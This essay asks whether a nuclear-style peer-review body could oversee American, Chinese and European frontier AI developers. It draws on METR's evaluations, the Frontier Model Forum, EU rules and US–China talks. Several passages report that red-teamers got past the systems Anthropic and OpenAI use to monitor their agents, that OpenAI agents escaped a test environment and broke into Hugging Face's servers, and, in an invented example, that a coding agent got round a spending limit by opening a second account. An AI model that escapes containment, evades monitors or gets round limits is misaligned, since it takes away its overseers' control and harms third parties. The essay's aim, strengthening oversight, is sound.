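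By February 2026 members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and details of improved safety procedures, according to its *Progress Update*. The Forum had set up legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. The American oil spill commission had expected oil companies to face difficulties over the same two issues. The Forum also planned to try sharing with frontier developers that were not members.

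The update does not include the number of reports or compare members' contributions. WANO could count the units that reported nothing and press them to report, but outsiders cannot tell whether any members of the Frontier Model Forum have reported nothing. Members are not obliged to report, and in a May 2026 brief the Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, which it describes as a formal notification.

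In October 2023 the Forum's founders and several philanthropists also announced an AI Safety Fund, which pays outside researchers. The fund's total of more than $10 million is about a tenth of INPO's annual budget.

*Frontier Model Forum*, an online article for businesses that buy AI, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were using the Forum to fight copying by Chinese companies. They shared ways to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model without permission. This may be a reasonable defence, but it makes Chinese developers unlikely to seek membership of the Forum.

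### An outside evaluator enters the companies

The most thorough reviews so far come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its staff specialize in testing AI and do not build models for a competitor, so they are independent evaluators more than peers. METR says it has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

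METR's earlier reviews relied mainly on what a company had written. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR examined the company's argument that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

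A pilot in early 2026 came closest to WANO's arrangements, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all accepted the same reviewer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger that AI agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve or refuse METR's disclosure of their non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

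METR has also tested safeguards by attacking them. METR's *Updates* describes how one of its employees spent three weeks trying to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Another did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises turned up new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected systems in use. WANO would send a team back to check such fixes, but METR had not verified OpenAI's, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes.

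### The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

In its most ambitious review, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may reach dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them.

The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The reviewers interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and studied internal figures on computing power, staff numbers, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR needed mostly to analyse data.

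Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through the review, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. METR therefore depended on Anthropic's records, much as WANO's monitoring between reviews depends on data from the plants.

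Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR's main public evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4.

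METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic said could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

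Anthropic did not control the conclusions. METR could also disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers at least know where evidence is missing. The public therefore learns more from METR than from WANO, but rival companies learn less, because WANO's members can read one another's results and Anthropic withheld its evidence to keep competitors from using it.

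The review also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, Anthropic had said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the threshold.

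METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR had no power to require this statement. The timing suggests that the review had some influence, although Anthropic may have been about to say so anyway.

METR disclosed weaknesses in its own position. One team member had discussed a role with Anthropic and turned down a job offer, so a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Like the IAEA's teams, METR works by invitation, so a developer that disliked its findings could choose not to invite it back.

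Anthropic changed its terms for outside reviewers shortly before the assessment ended. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a smaller review published in October, had relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access like an employee's. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, adds that the team's six members get company computers and desks, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

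Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. It was working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Other developers may follow, because signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Even with full access, a reviewer of an AI company would lack the agreed description of good work that WANO's teams have. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in September that talk of "auditing" AI companies was premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A company may also have trained its models, perhaps unintentionally, to do well on the available tests. WANO's reviewers rely heavily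 on judgement too, but they can compare a plant with about 200 others that have run for decades.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also need employees who will talk to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the company and the researchers disagree about why.

In an accident in July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak later said that OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him was the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Chan (2026) gives this account in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, a report for the Associated Press.

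Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, published on 8 October, the three said that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes their concern that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

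OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can welcome a reviewer and still punish an employee who passes on something outside the agreed limits. Outsiders don't know what the three shared, so they cannot judge whether it went beyond those limits. Either way, an engineer who reads that a colleague lost a job over contacts with METR has a reason to say less in the next interview.

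WANO settles such matters with its members before a review begins. AI companies and evaluators could likewise agree in writing on what staff may discuss and who decides in doubtful cases. Outside review at OpenAI continued, at least in public. On 22 October METR released its report on weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, although it covered the system as it stood in July.

### What Chinese developers have promised and shown

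Chinese developers have made several of the same promises as American ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework, to say which risks they would consider intolerable, and to explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing their models. The frameworks were due by February 2025. METR's list of published policies that month covered eight companies, none of them Chinese, though it may not have been complete.

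More of the big Chinese companies signed a domestic agreement. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with government backing. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and disclose more about what the models can do. The companies do most of this work themselves, and the agreement gives no rival or foreign evaluator the right to check it.

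The most detailed Chinese risk framework is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The laboratory has tested both Chinese and American models against the framework. Like OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, it examined the models but not the companies that developed them.

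Chinese developers face a government review before launch that American developers have mostly avoided. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required a company to complete a security assessment and register before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Officials question the model and examine the developer's safeguards, and the Cyberspace Administration of China can delay the launch. Much of the review concerns political content, so a model could pass easily and still be dangerous in other ways, but a company that fails cannot launch.

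Many Chinese developers also release their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone with enough computing power can test the models without permission. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models this way in 2025 and judged them less secure than American ones, and DeepSeek could not redact the results. Hostile reviewers can therefore test DeepSeek's models more freely than Anthropic's, but downloaded weights do not reveal how a company trains its models or what it has not released.

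No foreign evaluator is publicly known to have worked inside a Chinese developer as METR did at Anthropic. METR lists no Chinese company among its partners, and security worries on both sides, along with American law, would make such a visit difficult.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever the companies are based. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of July 2025 gives them a recognised way to meet those duties. Signing is optional, but a company that does not sign must show compliance another way.

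The code's chapter on safety and security covers only the most advanced models. A signatory writes a framework for managing severe risks and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model. The company must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model unless, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found no suitable evaluator.

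Signatories must also report serious incidents. Deadlines for the first report range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some harms to health. These reports go to the authorities, so unlike WANO's event reports, they do not automatically reach other developers whose models may have the same fault.

The French company Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, signed the code, as it had the Seoul commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese company.

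The AI Office has more power than any other reviewer described here except the Chinese regulator. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, obtain access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. From August 2026 the act also lets the Commission fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, but they belong to a regulator, and the code does not ask rivals such as Mistral and OpenAI to send engineers to visit each other.

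### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed French president Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. If they keep the second promise, the alerts could do for AI what WANO's event reports do for reactors, and across more than one country. But the Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and some reactor units don't report events to WANO, which shows how easily members can neglect such a promise.

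The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Not signing is weak evidence of how much outside testing Google and Meta will accept, since both had given METR access to internal models earlier that year. A company that did sign can refuse outside testers and still keep its promise on testing if it decides that a test would not be appropriate.

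## Could one body review American, Chinese and European AI developers?

The United States and China stayed out of the Paris Call, and a WANO for AI would need much more from them than a signature. Developers would have to believe that a rival's accident could hurt them. They would need practices they could show a competitor without giving away trade secrets, and experienced people they could spare for visits. The law and their governments would also have to permit the exchange. WANO's founders had most of these conditions in 1989. AI developers have some of them within the United States and very few between the United States and China.

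### Proposals for an industry body

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for a WANO for AI. The closest is *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which treats INPO and the insurer NEIL as a precedent for frontier AI. It calls American nuclear power "an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation" but acknowledges the objection that operators already had liability insurance before Three Mile Island. The precedent therefore supports insurance combined with expert inspection more than insurance alone. AI developers have no known equivalent of NEIL.

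In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The AI industry would pay for it and the federal government would supervise it. Reviews before a model's release would be voluntary at first, but could later become a condition of selling the model. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), rivals including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised the idea.

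An article in Lawfare argues that the Frontier Model Forum already provides part of the structure for such a body but lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model* suggests that each company have a board seat alongside independent directors and lend research and safety staff to the committees that write the audit rules.

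These plans resemble INPO more than WANO, because they rely on one country's government. They also have critics. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) concluded that self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient for frontier models, though it could lay the groundwork for formal rules. Axios reports a fear that the rules would suit the biggest companies, which already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification. That fear would be greater internationally, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights and could easily suspect that a standard written by American companies with closed models was meant to shut them out.

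### Do rivals have a stake in one another's safety?

After Chernobyl, nuclear operators knew they could lose their own plants because of another operator's accident. No AI accident has convinced developers that they face a similar risk. OpenAI's agents harmed another company when they broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, but the consequences were far less severe than Chernobyl's.

More than 1,200 researchers, engineers and executives have signed a statement urging the American government to support an international framework for slowing AI development if safety measures fall behind. *More than 1200 AI experts call for framework* lists signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Thinking Machines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed. The signatories blame competition for part of the danger, because no company or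 country wants to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

This is good evidence that people at rival firms fear the same thing. But they signed as individuals, all five companies are American, and supporting a framework for slowing down is different from opening one's offices to a competitor. The Decoder also notes that the signatories disagree among themselves.

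American developers may also face restrictions because a rival's model alarmed the government. In the summer of 2026, officials who were worried about cyberattacks restricted or delayed access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios reports that both interventions came within about five weeks. A company that expects fear of a rival's model to spread to its own has a reason to want that rival to be careful.

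Commercial incentives discourage AI developers from helping their rivals. Nuclear operators rarely compete for the same customers, but if a government suspended one developer's model, many of its users could switch to another's within days. An accident in China might help American companies if Washington responded by banning Chinese models. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Someone who believes that will see little reason to help a Chinese developer improve.

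Reviews could also backfire. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging competitors to release immature systems sooner. A developer might likewise treat a good review as permission to speed up.

Rival developers probably have the strongest shared stake in preventing harm that would spread beyond the responsible company's customers, such as an AI system escaping human control or a model helping someone make a biological weapon. They have little reason to care about each other's everyday failures, such as a chatbot's bad tax advice. A common body would therefore do best to concentrate on the worst dangers.

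### What could a developer show a rival?

Most nuclear operators bought their reactors from a supplier, so they could show visitors how they ran the plants without giving away a competitive advantage. An AI developer's main advantage is its methods. Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment to keep the details from competitors, so a competitor's engineers would presumably see less than METR did.

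Still, reviewers could examine the AI equivalents of much of what a WANO team examines without learning how a company trains its models. They could ask whether staff follow the company's own rules about copying weights, how long it took someone to notice a misbehaving agent, and who was allowed to switch it off. They could also look for cases in which managers launched a model over the testers' objections.

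Security is harder to review. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND and reports that no company had then reached level 3, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Every developer has an interest in its rivals' security, because thieves could run a stolen model without its safeguards. But thieves could also use a reviewer's list of security weaknesses to plan an attack. WANO lets its members read one another's results, but an AI body would have to keep security findings between the host and a few reviewers, and pass on general lessons only after the host had fixed the problem.

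American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety ran into a similar difficulty. Hatz cites a study by Ding, which found that sharing the more complex safety and security technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

Even careful reviewers would return to their own companies remembering what they saw. An AI body could exclude people who train models, and keep reviewers away from related work for some months after a visit. These rules would shrink an already small pool of reviewers. WANO can recruit from about 200 stations, whereas there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, and their security and safety specialists are in great demand. A small company such as Mistral would struggle to spare even a few. Hosts might also try to hire the reviewers, as Anthropic did with a member of METR's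 team.

### Export controls, competition law and bans on customers

American export rules generally treat showing controlled technology to a foreign visitor as an export, even if it happens in California. The rules matter most for advanced chips. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. AsiaOne reported that the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions that same week, including those on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. These measures do not forbid engineers from explaining how a company handles incidents, but lawyers would have to check every document, and such checks already limit what INPO can pass to WANO.

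On 16 October 2026, China published its own draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft would ban the export of core technology from models trained on key sensitive national data, and from agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. Exporting other technologies would require permission. Companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

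The draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not using them through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign reviewer could therefore probably test a Chinese model from outside, but might need official permission to take internal technical documents out of the country. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country, but a Chinese company would still want its ministry's approval before inviting reviewers in.

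Competition law is a problem even among allies. American, European and Chinese law all restrict agreements between competitors. Comparing safety practices is usually easy to defend, but if reviewers from three rival companies advised a fourth to delay a product, a court might see a conspiracy to keep the product off the market. The body could lower this risk by reporting weaknesses and leaving launch dates to the host and its regulator, as WANO does with new reactors. It could also ask the US Justice Department in advance whether the department would object to the reviews. The Frontier Model Forum has already made legal arrangements of this kind for its six American members.

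Some obstacles come from the companies. OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half Chinese-owned. American developers also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models, and the White House has taken up the complaint. In a memo, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). A company that won't sell its services to a Chinese rival is unlikely to host that rival's engineers for a three-week review.

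Each side also has reason to think that a visitor's government would see the visitor's notes. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. In July 2026 the commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers abroad, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). The American government can pressure companies too, as its interventions over Anthropic's and OpenAI's models showed. Soviet operators belonged to the state and still joined WANO, so state influence alone need not prevent cooperation. But AI reviews would be more sensitive than reactor operators' discussions of valves and shift handovers, because both governments want the systems AI developers work on for their armed forces.

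### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The first official talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. The Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

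Direct talks on AI safety then stopped until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. In September, at a summit in Washington, they added a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the governments had not explained which incidents would qualify. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

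When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation to keep it under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that China's official account mentions no specific safety mechanism. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

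In *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, is wary of expecting too much and recalls that earlier talks turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated disputes. Chinese state media say that Washington confuses AI safety with a blockade. Another obstacle is administrative. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through, an agreement between leaders "produces a channel rather than a process".

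Supporters of the talks mostly want to keep them small. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical best practices on subjects such as cybersecurity and unreliable systems. It also recommends leaving export controls and access to American models out of the talks, and sending technical experts along with senior officials. The Carnegie Endowment also rejects any deal that trades chips for safety promises.

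WANO began in a similar spirit, when American regulators encouraged the operators to conduct much of the exchange themselves. Neither government has publicly given AI developers comparable encouragement. The incident channel could lead to such an exchange, but only if the companies also receive the warnings. If a government keeps the warnings secret, it may protect its own networks but leave another developer to repeat the mistake.

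### An illustrative design

The following invented design shows what a common body might do within these limits. Its twelve members are six American developers, four Chinese and two European. Regional centres in San Francisco, Shanghai and Paris have equal numbers of seats on the board, and a small office in Singapore coordinates them.

The body starts with incident reports. Suppose a developer in Shanghai discovers that its coding agent has got round a spending limit by opening a second account. The developer sends its centre a short notice within three days and a fuller report within two months, explaining what the agent did, how staff noticed and why the limit failed. The report leaves out the model's design and any details that would help an attacker. A developer in California reads it and checks whether its own agents can open accounts. The Singapore office counts the reports and telephones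 any member that has sent none for a year, because some nuclear units sent no reports to WANO.

In the second year, members exchange visits without passing judgement, as nuclear operators did before their first reviews. Formal reviews begin in the third year and cover three subjects:

| Subject | What reviewers see | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Rules on who may copy weights, records of drills, how the company handles departing staff | The weights themselves, plans of the network |
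| Testing | Test plans, how much time testers had, cases in which managers overruled them | Training data and methods, scores of unreleased models |
| Incident response | Alarm records, who can stop an agent and how quickly, a simulated emergency | Customers' data, working methods of attack |

Only people from the host's own region review its security. For the other two subjects, the team includes a few people from another region if the law allows. They work on the host's premises or at a neutral site, on computers that aren't connected to the host's network. The team records areas for improvement, and some of its members return after six months to check progress on them.

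European reviewers may be especially useful, because a French engineer could probably visit both San Francisco and Shanghai more easily than American and Chinese engineers could visit each other's countries. If relations became too bad even for that, the centres could carry on separately, much as Energoatom's transfer to the Paris centre let Ukraine and Russia both stay in WANO.

The main weakness of the design is that reviewers would not see the models' weights or training. They could not tell whether a model had learned to deceive its testers, and they would miss a secret project altogether. WANO's neglect of reactor design mattered at Fukushima, and training methods may be an even bigger part of the risk in AI. Peer review could help conscientious companies catch careless mistakes, but governments or independent evaluators would still have to examine the models.

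### What it would cost

Reviewing each of the 12 developers once a year, with 15 reviewers working for three weeks per review, would take 12 × 15 × 3 = 540 person-weeks. At 45 working weeks a year, that is the work of 12 full-time staff, or one from each developer if they share the work equally. A single review would take 45 person-weeks. METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 took about 28, judging by its dates and team size.

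These figures leave out training, travel and writing. If those added two weeks per reviewer, the total would be 900 person-weeks, or 20 full-time staff. Another 40 people to run the offices and analyse incident reports would bring the body to 60, less than half the size of WANO before Fukushima. Companies that spend billions on computing could easily afford this. It would be harder to find 15 experienced people for each visit who were acceptable to the host and free to travel.

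### Can reviews keep up?

The deeper problem is that AI capabilities are advancing quickly relative to WANO's four-year review cycle. METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. If that rate continued, time horizons would grow about 100-fold in the two years before WANO's usual follow-up visit and roughly 10,000-fold over the full cycle.

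With yearly reviews, the time horizon would still double about three times between visits, a roughly tenfold increase. The longest horizon METR reported for a public model, 27 hours, would become about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The trend may not last, but even half that speed would be far faster than anything in nuclear power, where a reactor changes little in ten years.

Reviewers would have to come every 3.6 months to allow only one doubling between visits. The work would rise to 1,800 person-weeks a year, or 40 full-time staff, excluding training and travel. Employing that many people is affordable, but every developer would have reviewers on site for about three weeks out of every 16. Staff at nuclear plants found visits a chore even when they were much less frequent.

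A company's habits may change more slowly than its models, so a finding about ignored alarms could stay relevant through several releases. But developers are handing more of their work to AI agents, and an agent may now do the job of the person who ignored the alarm. It would make more sense to tie reviews to events, such as a serious incident or a decision to give agents new powers, than to a fixed schedule. Between visits, the centres could follow a few agreed figures, as WANO now does. They would also need to revise their written standards far more often than WANO does.

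### Neutral reviewers, an alliance or an agency

If competitors cannot inspect one another, evaluators that do not sell models could review them instead. METR, an American evaluator, has already seen unreleased work that Anthropic would not show a rival. But such evaluators have less experience of running a large AI company, and the companies would lose what their own engineers could learn by reviewing others. Beijing would also be unlikely to regard an American evaluator as neutral. American and Chinese evaluators could instead review developers in their own countries against the same written standard, then compare methods and general findings. Neither country would have to admit foreign inspectors, but each would have to rely largely on trust in the other's evaluators.

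A body for allied countries would face fewer legal barriers and could start sooner. According to Axios, Altman has proposed an American-led forum that would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. Belfield would allow advanced chips only into countries whose regulation an international agency had certified. He also describes a project in which the United States and its allies would build frontier models together, and thinks it could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to big technology companies or single states.

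INPO worked in one country for ten years before WANO existed, so there is a precedent for starting small. But an alliance would leave out the developers that American officials worry about most, and its hold over them might not last. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200 chips because they were trying to build their own, although he thought they were many years behind. Hatz's review also cites the Baruch Plan as a warning. The United States offered in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could respond to an American-led club by forming its own. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026.

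An intergovernmental agency could in principle include everyone. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), whose signatories included Anthropic's Amodei, set out a modest early version, a panel to inform policymakers and the public. Belfield's much more ambitious International AI Agency would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, begin by testing frontier models and eventually inspect data centres. He accepts that building such institutions may take years or decades.

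People who propose an "IAEA for AI" usually mean the part of the IAEA that checks whether states are secretly making weapons, which is separate from its safety reviews. That approach suits governments that suspect each other of cheating, but requires more authority than WANO has ever had. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 of the tools that the IAEA uses for this work. A public database of news, research papers and company announcements seemed highly feasible because it needs nobody's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers got a medium rating, and full inventories of data-centre hardware got a low one because no international body has the power to demand them.

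Hatz lists the main reasons critics consider the nuclear comparison misleading, including that AI has countless civilian uses, private companies lead its development, it is hard to detect, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. She replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can also show what will not work. Politics is a more immediate obstacle than these differences. An agency with authority over American developers would need the US government's consent, and Trump's speech in Shenzhen leaves little hope of that.
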